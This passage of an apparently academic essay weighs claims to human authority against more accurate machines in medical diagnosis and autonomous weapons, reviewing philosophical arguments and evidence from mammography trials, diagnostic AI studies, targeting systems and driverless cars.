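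An AI could have NICE's endorsement, be tested on every relevant group of patients, and miss fewer cancers than doctors in each group, yet give individual answers that nobody can explain. On Berz's account, doctors would have a duty to run this AI but no duty to act on what it finds. If Mishra is right, they ought to act on its findings unless they have a specific reason not to. Further trials would not settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept that the AI is more accurate. Anyone who sides with Berz has to believe that doctors owe their patients a decision that a person can explain, even if more cancers are missed as a result.

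## Reasons to keep human authority even when machines are more accurate

Berz's demand for a decision that a person can explain is one claim to human authority that a machine's accuracy alone does not defeat. To test the others, suppose that a machine makes fewer wrongful errors than any arrangement that leaves the decision with a person, and that everyone involved knows this. A claim to human authority must then be important enough to justify additional deaths or injuries.

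The strength of a claim to human authority depends largely on who holds it. A patient who asks for a human diagnosis takes on the extra risk themselves and can change their mind, while a doctor or officer who wants to keep the decision puts the risk on other people. If a claim exists for the sake of the person at risk, that person can waive it, and the doctor or officer can't then insist on it for them.

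### Respect for the person killed

In 2016 the philosopher Robert Sparrow conceded that autonomous weapons confined to a suitable area might identify submarines, combat aircraft and tanks more reliably than people do, but he doubted that outperforming human soldiers was enough to justify using them. He argued that an officer can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants on the grounds that other units kill three. That is right about negligence, but a commander who has to choose between two units and knowingly sends the one that will kill more civilians must also justify that choice.

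Sparrow's main objection draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that people must treat even their enemies in war as persons. For Nagel, whatever one does to someone intentionally must be aimed at that person "as a subject". A soldier who shoots at an enemy responds to the fact that the enemy is fighting. When a machine picks the target, nobody seems to have decided that this person should die.

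Sparrow accepted much of the obvious reply, which is that a robot that is not a moral agent is a tool, so the relation Nagel cares about could hold between the people killed and the officer who launched it. The officer doesn't know who they will be, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow therefore shifted his objection to what killing by robot expresses. Armies are not allowed to mutilate enemy corpses, although the dead feel nothing, because doing so shows contempt for their humanity. Convention partly determines what counts as contempt, and Sparrow thought that most people already regard sending a robot to kill someone as deeply disrespectful.

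Conventions change, as *Just War and Robots' Killings* points out in reply. Artillery kills from a distance and at random, yet nobody now thinks it more disrespectful than fighting face to face. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to armed robots much as they got used to self-checkout machines. That prediction doesn't show that using the robots would be respectful today. A better reply is that keeping the convention about corpses requires almost no sacrifice, while a convention against more accurate weapons leads to more civilian deaths, which is a reason to change it. Sparrow worries mainly about disrespect towards fighters, since they are the weapon's intended targets. On his view, civilians should accept more risk so that fighters can die in a more respectful way.

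Heyns's report to the United Nations raises a stricter objection, that it might be inherently wrong to let robots decide whom to kill, even if they would save lives on average. If it is, Heyns writes, no other consideration can justify using them. There could then never be an obligation to use robots that comply better with the law, a possibility he raises elsewhere in the report.

Heyns argues that "a human being somewhere" must decide to use lethal force and take on the moral cost of each life lost. Machines can't do this because they "lack morality and mortality", and he mentions the complaint that they would treat people like vermin. But that human being could be the commander who launches the weapon. Heyns could answer that the commander never considers each life, but neither does an officer who orders an artillery barrage. If that makes the barrage wrong too, the objection is not specific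 to machines.

### The freedom to hold fire

The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but doesn't require them to. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may be more precise than human-controlled ones. They object that such weapons would systematically apply all the force the law allows, whereas a person can always choose not to. Heyns similarly worried that machines built to meet the minimum standards for soldiers could never exceed them.

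Suppose that soldiers come across 100 lawful targets, spare 10 of them out of pity, and kill 3 civilians by mistake. A machine in the same situation kills all 100 targets and 1 civilian. Killing a lawful target is not a wrongful harm, so the machine is the more accurate decider, even though it kills 101 people and the soldiers kill 93. A measure that counts only wrongful errors leaves out the 10 people the soldiers spared, so assuming that the machine errs less does not defeat this claim to human authority.

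One reply is that designers can build restraint into the machine. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, accepts everything that supporters say about accuracy and concludes that machines so capable would seldom need to kill. But a programmed rule to spare soldiers who are bathing is not mercy, because nobody chooses to be merciful at the time. The difference probably doesn't matter to the soldier who is spared, but it matters to Shany and Shereshevsky because they think the freedom to refrain from killing is fundamental to human dignity. Their view places part of the value of mercy in the person who chooses. That part is much harder to defend when more people die as a result, since a soldier's interest in having the chance to show mercy seems a poor reason to let two more civilians die.

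### A fresh judgment in each case

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, are dissatisfied with the usual explanations of why machines shouldn't decide to kill. Lieblich (2016) explains the difficulty in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to government experts in Geneva. Someone who judges weapons by results has no objection once the results are good enough, while someone who objects on principle has to prefer more deaths merely because the alternative involves a machine.

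Their alternative comes from administrative law, which governs how officials use power over individuals. In most wars today, a strong state fights an armed group in a place where no accountable government protects the civilians. The attacking state therefore has power over those civilians much as an official has power over a citizen. Officials must consider each case on its merits and may not commit themselves to a decision in advance. Lieblich argues that an army makes such a commitment when it launches an autonomous weapon, because the algorithm fixes the response before anyone knows who will be there.

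On this view, the programmers' judgment isn't enough because they exercised it too early, when they wrote the software. The commander's judgment at launch isn't enough either. If the commander can foresee exactly what the weapon will do, the weapon is too simple to follow the law of war, and if not, the commander hasn't considered the people it will kill.

Lieblich gives two reasons for the duty to exercise discretion. Officials who keep adjusting to circumstances make better decisions in the long run, and respect for individuals requires someone to consider their particular case. The first reason fails if the machine makes fewer errors in the long run. The second still holds, but it requires more individual consideration than armies usually give. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, an order is a reason to stop weighing the reasons for oneself, and the law generally expects soldiers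 to disobey only manifestly unlawful orders. So the soldier who fires often exercises little discretion, although someone higher in the chain of command may have considered the target.

Administrative law also tolerates rules more than the argument implies. In British Oxygen v Minister of Technology, which Lieblich cites for the duty, the judges let a ministry generally refuse grants for cheap items, as long as officials would listen to anyone with something new to say. Neither a pilot nor a machine gives people under attack that chance to be heard.

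Lieblich also asks whether a state would let such a system make decisions about its own citizens. European law already gave people some protection against decisions based solely on automated processing, and a state that won't subject its own people to such decisions should explain to foreigners why it subjects them to such decisions. The question is a good test for hypocrisy, but if the machine really is safer, a state that keeps it away from its own citizens protects them less well.

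The objection applies only as long as machines lack what Lieblich calls metacognition, roughly the ability to reflect on one's own thinking. A machine that could tell when its rules didn't fit a case, and reconsider, would meet the objection. The objection therefore supports a claim to a decider with this ability, which so far only people are supposed to have.

### Someone to answer for the death

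In 2007 Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow could find nobody to try in the machine's case:

- The designers built the machine to learn from experience, so they could not predict or control what it did.
- The commander sent it into battle, but commanders are not responsible when an autonomous subordinate departs from its orders.
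- The machine can't be punished unless it can suffer, and a machine that could suffer would probably be a moral agent whose life mattered too, so sending it in place of a soldier would save nothing.

If somebody must be responsible for every killing in war, it follows that armies may not use such weapons.

Simpson and Müller answer with the case of child soldiers. A child may be too young to be fully responsible for a killing, but the adults who armed the child clearly are. In the same way, an adult who hands a learner the car keys and stays at home is responsible if the learner crashes.

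This reply works well only if the machine is bad at its job. Arming a child is negligent because children lack the competence to use weapons properly. But we are assuming that the machine is more competent than the soldiers it replaces, so nobody is negligent in using it. If it still kills a civilian, there may be no one to blame, and Simpson and Müller accept this. They compare the weapon to an anti-malarial drug that makes some patients hallucinate. If society decides that one such patient in 1,000 is tolerable and the drug does no worse, the manufacturer isn't to blame for the hallucinations, though it may still owe compensation.

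If the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs was right that nobody was to blame for the deaths the Vincennes caused, then human armies also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. A rule that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death would make it impossible to use human soldiers as well as machines.

Victims' families can reasonably demand other things, such as an explanation, compensation and a fix for whatever went wrong. Heyns suggests assigning responsibility before a weapon goes into use, fitting it with recording devices, and reviewing the footage every time it kills. A family might learn more from that than from a frightened soldier's memory. He also argues that accountability deters violations, but the benefit of deterrence is fewer wrongful deaths, and the assumption that the machine is more accurate already includes that benefit. The remaining reason to keep a human decider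 is the wish to have a person who deserves punishment, and acting on it means accepting additional victims.

### Killing without moral reasons

Strawser, who defends the duty to use drones, has also joined Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins in objecting to autonomous weapons. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes their central example. A sociopath joins an army that is fighting a just war. He obeys orders and follows every rule about whom he may attack, but he never treats the harm he does as a reason to refrain. Purves and colleagues think it is wrong to send such a man to decide who lives and dies, and that an autonomous weapon resembles him because it can't act for moral reasons either.

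The example is hard to judge because we expect a sociopath to behave worse when nobody is watching. But if he would kill one civilian where decent soldiers would kill three, people living nearby have good reason to want him there. Something may still be wrong with the way he kills, but a commander who sends him because fewer civilians will die is acting for an excellent moral reason. Dombrovszki similarly argues that the requirement of right intention applies to commanders and politicians rather than to each soldier.

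Purves and colleagues noticed that their objection seems to condemn driverless cars, which also make choices that kill people without acting for moral reasons. They respond that cars have a peaceful purpose and make life-and-death choices only rarely, whereas weapons make them constantly. Dombrovszki replies that the difference in frequency is slight, since killing combatants is legitimate and only accidental civilian deaths should count. But Purves and colleagues object to a machine's deciding to kill anyone, including combatants, so this reply doesn't answer their objection.

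Medical screening is a harder case for Purves and colleagues. A program that reads mammograms has a peaceful purpose, but many times a day it makes decisions that could lead to a patient's death. Their objection applies to the program if what matters is how often a system makes such decisions, but not if what matters is the system's purpose. Purpose seems to matter more, since few people think a program wrongs a patient by finding her cancer without caring about her. But then the objection is to intentional killing and has little to do with how serious the decision is. Purves and colleagues are willing to apply their argument more widely, and say it is plausible that no autonomous system could meet the high bar they would set for morally serious decisions.

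Purves and colleagues don't claim that their objection is absolute. They discuss a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Their objection applies to this mine, because it chooses its victims without moral reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which doesn't choose its victims. They accept this odd result but would weigh the objection against the civilians the improved mine would spare. They say autonomous weapons in general might likewise be permissible if they were significantly better than soldiers in moral terms.

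### The patient's refusal and the doctor's judgment

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Their reasons are that doctors help patients form and act on their own values, that AI systems can be biased and opaque, and that a patient can rationally worry about what AI will do to health care and society. The worry about bias is much weaker if the machine is more accurate for patients like this one. The other two reasons don't depend on its accuracy. A patient could believe that a program reads scans better than her doctor and still refuse it because she doesn't want to help build a health service without doctors.

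In the earlier example of missed cancers, a patient who refuses the AI accepts an additional risk of 3 in 1,000. People take comparable risks with their own health for much weaker reasons. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) observes that respect for patients extends to choices made against rational reasons, even "to the point of arbitrariness".

The claim to refuse a machine's diagnosis is weaker when refusal puts someone else at risk. A parent who refuses the machine for a child is risking the child's life, and a patient with a contagious disease may infect others if the diagnosis is wrong. Refusing a machine is also different from demanding a human expert. If a hospital has kept only a few radiologists, each patient who insists on one makes other people wait. A right to refuse limits what the hospital may do to the patient, but it takes a further argument to establish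 how many radiologists the hospital must employ.

Doctors are in a different position. According to *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, a doctor's freedom to decide exists only to promote the patient's health and well-being, and may give way if something else does that better. Doctors have no right to ignore an AI that would help the patient, but they may, and sometimes must, reject a recommendation when there are arguments that it is wrong for this patient. The paper holds that doctors still need this freedom because current tools are limited, but that reason doesn't apply here, where we assume the machine is more accurate.

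Doctors can also appeal to conscience. The International Code of Medical Ethics lets them refuse to take part in a lawful procedure, such as an abortion, but only if refusing doesn't harm the patient or endanger the patient's health. A doctor who finds it degrading to defer to software could step aside and refer the patient to a colleague, but nothing in the rule allows the doctor to stay and give a worse diagnosis.

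The doctor's claim is more sympathetic if it rests on honesty, since a doctor who sees nothing on the scan can't sincerely say that it shows a tumour. But the doctor can be honest without overruling the machine, by saying that the program has found something, that it is right more often than doctors when the two disagree, and that the patient should have a biopsy.

### Choosing before knowing whom the errors will strike

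If a claim to human authority exists to benefit the person at risk, we can ask what that person would choose if they didn't know whom the errors would harm. In the example of 10,000 cases, choosing the human means accepting an additional risk of about 1 in 333. Most people would probably want more in return than knowing that a person made the decision.

Some people might prefer a human decider even when a machine is more accurate. Simpson and Müller mention research on people who would rather pay a higher price for a product than a lower one that includes a tax. Similarly, someone might prefer a larger risk of being killed by a human to a smaller risk of being killed by a robot, perhaps out of an ancient horror of being hunted. That preference is coherent, but it would have to be common to justify a policy for everyone, and people who don't share it would bear the extra risk for others' peace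 of mind.

There is some evidence of what people at risk want. Brian Williams has argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army because the army was much more destructive. Sparrow answers that consent given under such a threat is coerced, and he is right that it can't justify attacking these people. But if an attack is coming either way, their preference is still relevant to how it is carried out, because ignoring it would also expose them to the more destructive method.

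In the earlier example, the soldiers killed 93 people and the machine killed 101. A civilian would want the machine, but an enemy fighter would want the soldiers, who might spare him. Someone with an equal chance of being anybody in the area would also want the soldiers. It may be that fighters' wish to survive doesn't count because they are liable to attack, but that judgment about liability doesn't follow from what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance.

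A deeper objection is that some things are wrong even if everyone would choose them in advance. The philosopher John Harris imagined a lottery that kills a healthy person at random whenever their organs would save at least two others. The lottery would raise everyone's chance of survival, so everyone would have a selfish reason to join, yet most people think it would be murder. If Nagel's demand for respect likewise holds whatever people would choose in advance, it still applies even though civilians would choose the machine.

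The comparison with the lottery helps the critics less than it seems to. The lottery kills its victims as a means of saving others. A machine that hits a civilian by mistake, or misses a tumour, doesn't use anyone that way, and the human it replaced made more such mistakes. The comparison fits enemy fighters better, because the weapon is meant to kill them. A constraint that holds regardless of what people would choose is therefore most plausible for weapons that target people, and has little bearing on weapons aimed at missiles or programs that read scans.

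### How many lives a claim is worth

Of these claims, only Heyns's would hold no matter how many lives machines would save, and he makes it conditional on machine killing being inherently wrong. An absolute claim would require human deciders even if they would wrongly kill 1,000 people and machines would wrongly kill one. Anyone who rejects that result has to say roughly how many lives saved would be enough to override the claim.

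If human authority gives way only when the machine would save some fixed number of lives, such as 50, the result depends on how many decisions are counted together. In the example of 10,000 cases, the machine prevents 30 errors, or 0.003 per decision. If each error is a death, an officer making one decision would save 0.003 lives on average by using the machine, far below the threshold. A ministry setting the rule for 100,000 decisions would save 300, well above it. The same threshold would therefore require the officer to keep the decision and the ministry to take it away from the officer, even though the machine is the same.

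Assigning a value to each human decision avoids this. Suppose having a person decide is worth some fraction of a wrongful death each time. The human should then keep the decision only if that fraction is more than 0.003, or about 1/333. At 1/1,000, having humans make all 10,000 decisions would justify 10 extra deaths, but it would cause 30. If a second human breaks ties between the first human and the machine, this adds about 3 errors instead of 30, and the threshold falls to 0.0003, or about 1/3,333.

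The claims also differ in who can give them up and in which duty they block.

| Claim | Who can waive it | When it yields | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for the person killed | Unclear, and targets never get the chance | Never, on Heyns's condition | Replacing the human in decisions to kill |
| Freedom to hold fire | Nobody on the target's behalf | When enough civilians would die for it | Replacing the human, unless the machine shows similar restraint |
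| Fresh judgment in each case | The person affected, if asked | When machines can exercise real discretion | Replacing the human, or promising always to follow the machine |
| Someone to answer for the death | Victims and their families, in part | When someone accepts responsibility in advance | Replacement until then |
| Acting for moral reasons | Probably nobody | When the machine is significantly better | Replacing the human in decisions to kill |
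| Patient's refusal | The patient | When others would bear the cost | All three duties, for that patient |
| Doctor's independent judgment | Not the doctor's to keep or waive | When something else serves the patient better | Following the machine against specific evidence |

The claims about war give an officer no reason to avoid consulting the machine, and they allow a duty to follow it in most cases. If an officer looks at the target, sees that the machine disagrees, and defers to it because it is more likely to be right, the officer has still considered the case and acted out of concern for civilians. Of all the claims, only a patient's refusal can rule out running the program at all.

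Keeping a human in the decision satisfies these claims only if the human can really disagree. Heyns notes that a supervisor with the power to stop a robot may still be out of the loop in practice if the robot decides in nanoseconds. Shany and Shereshevsky report a similar criticism of software that recommends targets, which is that people may defer to it so readily that they have little real control. But an overseer who can really disagree also adds errors, such as the 15 in the example of 10,000 cases, and a claim that requires such an overseer has to be important enough to justify them.

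## What comparisons of human and machine errors have shown

Honoring a claim to human authority leads to more deaths only if machines make fewer wrongful errors than people. To test this, researchers would ideally give people and machines the same cases, in the proportions found in real work, including healthy patients and harmless trucks. Someone independent would determine the correct answers, and the researchers would count false alarms as well as misses. They would also test each arrangement a hospital or army could choose, such as the machine alone or the machine with a person checking it. A large Swedish trial of breast screening comes fairly close to this ideal.

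### Breast screening in Sweden

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI program decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and helped them detect cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group.

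| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists who used AI caught a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. The gain held across ages and breast densities, which partly answers Berz's worry that a good average can hide harm to a minority.

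In the last row, cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference, because the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did.

The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, yet only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group. Most of the additional cancers found with AI therefore probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would have surfaced later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily. The increase was in invasive cancers rather than in those still confined to where they began, which makes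 it less likely that the additional cancers were harmless. But the trial measured missed cancers, and nobody yet knows how many deaths the AI prevented.

The trial also did not test the AI on its own, since at least one radiologist read every scan. But the AI did reduce radiologists' reading by 44%, according to earlier results from the same trial summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. A hospital could cite the trial to justify dropping the second reader on scans the AI rates as low-risk, but not to justify dropping both readers.

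### Simulated patients

The gap between machine and human accuracy looks much larger in Microsoft's results. The company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Microsoft published the study in Science in October 2026.

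*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, explains how the simulation works. The doctor or the AI gets a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the case file answers, and makes up a plausible result if the file doesn't mention the test. Another model judges whether the final diagnosis matches the published one. MAI-DxO is a language model that plays a panel of doctors. One doctor keeps track of the possible diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one.

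The panel seems to help. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, the same model attributed his symptoms to his antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431 on tests. The panel asked him about hand sanitiser first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

But every patient in the hard cases has a serious illness. The test therefore doesn't penalize a decider who always suspects a rare disease, though in an ordinary clinic the same habit would send many healthy people for biopsies. The 2025 paper states that its test could not measure false alarms for this reason. The emergency cases partly answer this objection, because the system kept a large lead on patients more like those a hospital sees every day.

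The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. In the 2025 version, 21 generalists worked without search engines or colleagues and got 19.9% of the cases right. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians in the later study scored 22% without references and 36% with them, so textbooks and online sources alone closed almost a quarter of the gap with the AI system. Neither version included teams of specialists, whom a generalist would normally consult about a puzzling case. Specialists would probably not close the whole gap, but a hospital that has them needs to know how much of it would remain.

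A simulation also leaves out much of what makes diagnosis hard. Nobody examines the patient, no patient gets worse while waiting for a result, and a dangerous test adds expense but harms no one. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently.

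In another 2026 study in Science, researchers gave OpenAI's o1-preview, now an old model, standard teaching cases and information from the charts of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. M3 Global Research reports that across the tasks the model named the correct diagnosis or something close about 80% of the time, more often than the clinicians did. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) still advises doctors to use such models for second opinions until someone tests them on patients as they arrive.

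A model can also score well on final diagnoses but be weak at earlier steps. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes research in which models usually reached the right final answer but did worse at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors need that list when they first see a patient, to decide what to rule out.

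### Doctors who overrule the machine

A doctor using a more accurate machine can still do worse than the machine alone. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases, and half of the physicians had GPT-4. Those who had it scored 76% and those who didn't scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The researchers knew how to prompt the model and many of the physicians probably didn't, so training might close some of the gap.

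Doctors can also trust a machine too much. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Even the most experienced radiologists followed bad advice on scans they would probably have rated correctly without it.

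Seniority is a poor guide to who benefits from AI overall, and this weakens the case for letting only senior doctors override it. Feiyang Yu and colleagues studied 140 radiologists reading chest x-rays and found that years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict whose accuracy would improve. Weaker radiologists didn't consistently gain more than stronger ones either.

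Overriding a machine's answer to a yes-or-no question improves accuracy only if the override is right more than half the time. The radiologists who contradicted an AI about children's fractures were right well over half the time. But in those cases a majority of a group of radiologists disagreed with the AI, and a hospital can't convene a group for every scan. The clinicians who rejected a program's advice about ear disease gave the correct diagnosis only about a third of the time.

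A hospital could therefore record how each doctor's overrides turn out, though the record would take a while to become useful. A doctor who is right in 7 of 10 overrides may just be lucky, since someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 17% of the time.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three jobs for a human overseer, which may help explain why the results differ so much. The easiest is to take over when the machine fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Catching its mistakes is harder, because the overseer must recognise a mistake and have an effective way to intervene. The hardest is synergy, in which the overseer corrects the machine when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, so that the pair does better than either would alone. Many arguments for keeping a doctor in charge depend on synergy, but the doctor's training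 and working hours may allow only the first job.

### Alarms that did not sound

Hospitals also use models to monitor patients and estimate their risk of dying. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested whether such models respond when a patient's condition worsens. One of their methods, gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a patient's record in the direction that changes the model's output most. This lets researchers create records of dangerously ill patients that are rare in the data and check whether the predicted risk rises as it should.

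Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) reports that models trained only on patient data failed to recognise about 66% of injuries that could lead to death in hospital. According to TechTarget, the models for predicting deaths in hospital raised no alert for low blood sugar or very slow breathing. Any nurse would worry about breathing that slow. TechTarget also reports that the models overrated moderate injuries and underrated severe ones.

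A plausible explanation is that staff treat such patients at once, so the records contain few examples of what happens without prompt treatment. The pneumonia program that rated asthma patients as low-risk had a similar problem. Adding records from the same hospitals might not help, because those patients also received prompt treatment.

These tests show that a model can have a good average score while missing the emergencies it is meant to catch, since emergencies make up a small part of the average. They do not show that doctors predict deaths better. Pias and colleagues used public datasets and constructed cases, and the 66% is a failure rate on those tests, not a count of patients harmed on wards. The models also differ greatly from the language models in Microsoft's study.

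### Soldiers and autonomous weapons

There is no public equivalent of the Swedish trial for weapons. In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Trabucco and Heller found that systematic comparison of autonomous weapons and soldiers was "completely absent". If an army has run one since, it doesn't seem to have published the results.

Trabucco and Heller propose that researchers take a rule of war, work out which mental tasks a decider must perform to obey it, and measure how well soldiers and machines now perform each task. The researchers would then estimate how much soldiers and machines could each improve, and identify the situations in which one is likely to do better than the other.

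One of their examples is a civilian truck carrying building supplies, parked where enemy forces are operating. To spare it, the decider must recognise that the object is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load is not ammunition. If a decider gets each of these right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 81% of the time. If a tarpaulin covers the load, the last task may be impossible for both humans and machines.

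The other example is a real event. American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a group of women and girls cutting grass in an area where others had attacked US forces. The soldiers mistook them for men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them, and mistook their sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all between 6 and 17 years old.

Trabucco and Heller think a machine would eventually do better in such cases. It doesn't tire, and holding a gun doesn't make it more likely to see guns, a bias that psychologists have found in people. They also write that a machine won't mistake civilians for fighters merely because it expects to find the enemy. That claim is doubtful, because a program trained on images in which most people in a certain area were fighters has a similar expectation built in. It could also easily have learned to classify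 people without headscarves as men.

Existing figures on soldiers' mistakes are hard to use because they don't give an error rate. Trabucco and Heller cite research attributing nearly half of the civilian casualties in the Afghan war to misidentification. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. These figures show that soldiers make terrible mistakes, but nobody counted how often soldiers looked at a civilian or a friendly tank and correctly held fire. The share of vehicles lost to friendly fire is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed only eight.

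The figures for AI targeting tools are no better. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven system did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved since then, and recognising a tank is only one step in deciding whether to attack it. The same year, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had checked a sample of the people in Gaza whom a program called Lavender marked as militants, and had found it right about 90% of the time. The program had marked as many as 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate could mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked. The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants. Nobody can say whether a 10% error rate is better or worse than that of intelligence officers working unaided without knowing how often they make the same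 mistake.

When targets are rare, even a highly accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Trabucco and Heller mention a security system that identifies, with nearly 95% accuracy, the weapons people carry through a doorway. Suppose a weapon system correctly classified 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people, in a town where 1 person in 100 is armed. Of 10,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 who are armed, but also 495 of the 9,900 who are not, so about five out of six people it flagged would be unarmed.

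Schmitt and Thurnher only implied a legal duty to use autonomous weapons wherever they comply with the law better than soldiers do. Trabucco and Heller state that duty outright, despite the missing evidence. They also suggest that, for now, weapons that can't reliably tell who is a fighter should attack only unquestionably lawful targets. With that limit, the weapons could outperform soldiers much more easily, but the comparison would be less informative about how they would perform in towns.

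### Driverless cars

In the largest comparison in the field, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo reported in 2025 on 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This supports replacing the driver, at least in the places and weather where Waymo operates, and so goes further than the evidence from hospitals. The study provides little evidence about deaths, because American drivers are involved in roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected over the distance studied. The comparison was possible because police record crashes whoever is driving, whereas armies have no comparable record of ordinary decisions to shoot or hold fire.

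### Why a tested machine may do worse in use

A program can be less accurate in a new setting than where it was developed. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a program that predicts which patients in neurological intensive care will die. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the first as higher-risk 84% of the time in data from the original source and 80% of the time in data from elsewhere, a modest drop. But only 30% of the patients it flagged as high-risk in the new data died. A hospital would be using the model well if it watched flagged patients more closely, but giving up on them would mean abandoning many people who would have lived.

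In war, conditions also change because enemy soldiers, unlike tumours, disguise themselves on purpose. Paul Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* how US Marines spent days helping engineers train a system to detect people, and then eight of them tried to sneak past it. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them, though any human guard would have noticed the two giggling under the box.

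Trabucco and Heller, quoting Schmitt and Thurnher, rightly reply that weaker enemies have fooled human soldiers for centuries by pretending to be civilians. But a trick that works on one machine works on every copy until engineers fix it, while soldiers warn each other the same evening. An enemy could also make civilian vehicles look like military ones so that the machine kills civilians. A test in which nobody tries to cause such mistakes will tend to overstate how safe the weapon is.

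Rare disasters are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a weapon spares 30 civilians per 10,000 decisions, as in the earlier example, but has a hidden flaw that occasionally makes it destroy a crowded shelter and kill 100 people. The flaw cancels the benefit if it shows up more than once in about 33,000 decisions. By a statistical rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3/*n*. The weapon would therefore need about 100,000 realistic tests without such a disaster before we could be confident that it was better. Soldiers destroy shelters too, so a fair comparison would subtract their rate, but that rate is just as hard to measure.

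Copies of a machine also make the same mistakes. If two radiologists each miss 20% of cancers, and their misses are independent, they both miss only 4%. Two copies of a program that misses 20% still miss 20%, because both miss the same cancers. Real radiologists find the same tumours difficult, so their misses overlap too, but less completely. Comparing one reader with one program therefore understates what a hospital loses when it replaces both readers with the program. Testing 50 copies on the same 1,000 scans also provides no more evidence than testing one copy.

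One advantage of shared mistakes is that engineers can correct all the copies at once. To find such mistakes, Gaube and colleagues recommend overseers who review results across many cases rather than overruling the machine in single cases. Someone who reviews a year of results can tell bad luck from a flaw in the software, which a doctor can't do from one missed tumour. The reviewer can also spot a group of patients for whom the machine does badly.

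All of this assumes that someone eventually learns the right answer. In medicine they usually do, though the Swedish researchers had to wait up to two years for missed cancers to appear. After an air strike, there may be no test that settles who was killed. Witnesses leave, bodies are hard to identify, and the two sides disagree about who was a fighter. The label can be wrong even when the facts are clear. Lavender's reported 90% figure measured whether people had links to Hamas, but someone who worked for Hamas as a clerk could have such links and still be a civilian under the law of war. The program could have done considerably worse if it had been scored on whether the people were lawful targets. A machine trained on labels like these would learn the mistake, and a test that used the same labels would count it as correct.

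### How strong a duty the evidence supports

In breast screening programmes like Sweden's, the evidence supports a duty to consult AI, and the view that one radiologist is enough for scans the AI rates as low-risk. It doesn't support a duty to follow the AI when a radiologist disagrees, because the radiologists in the trial were free to disagree with it and nobody knows whether they would have caught more cancers by always following it.

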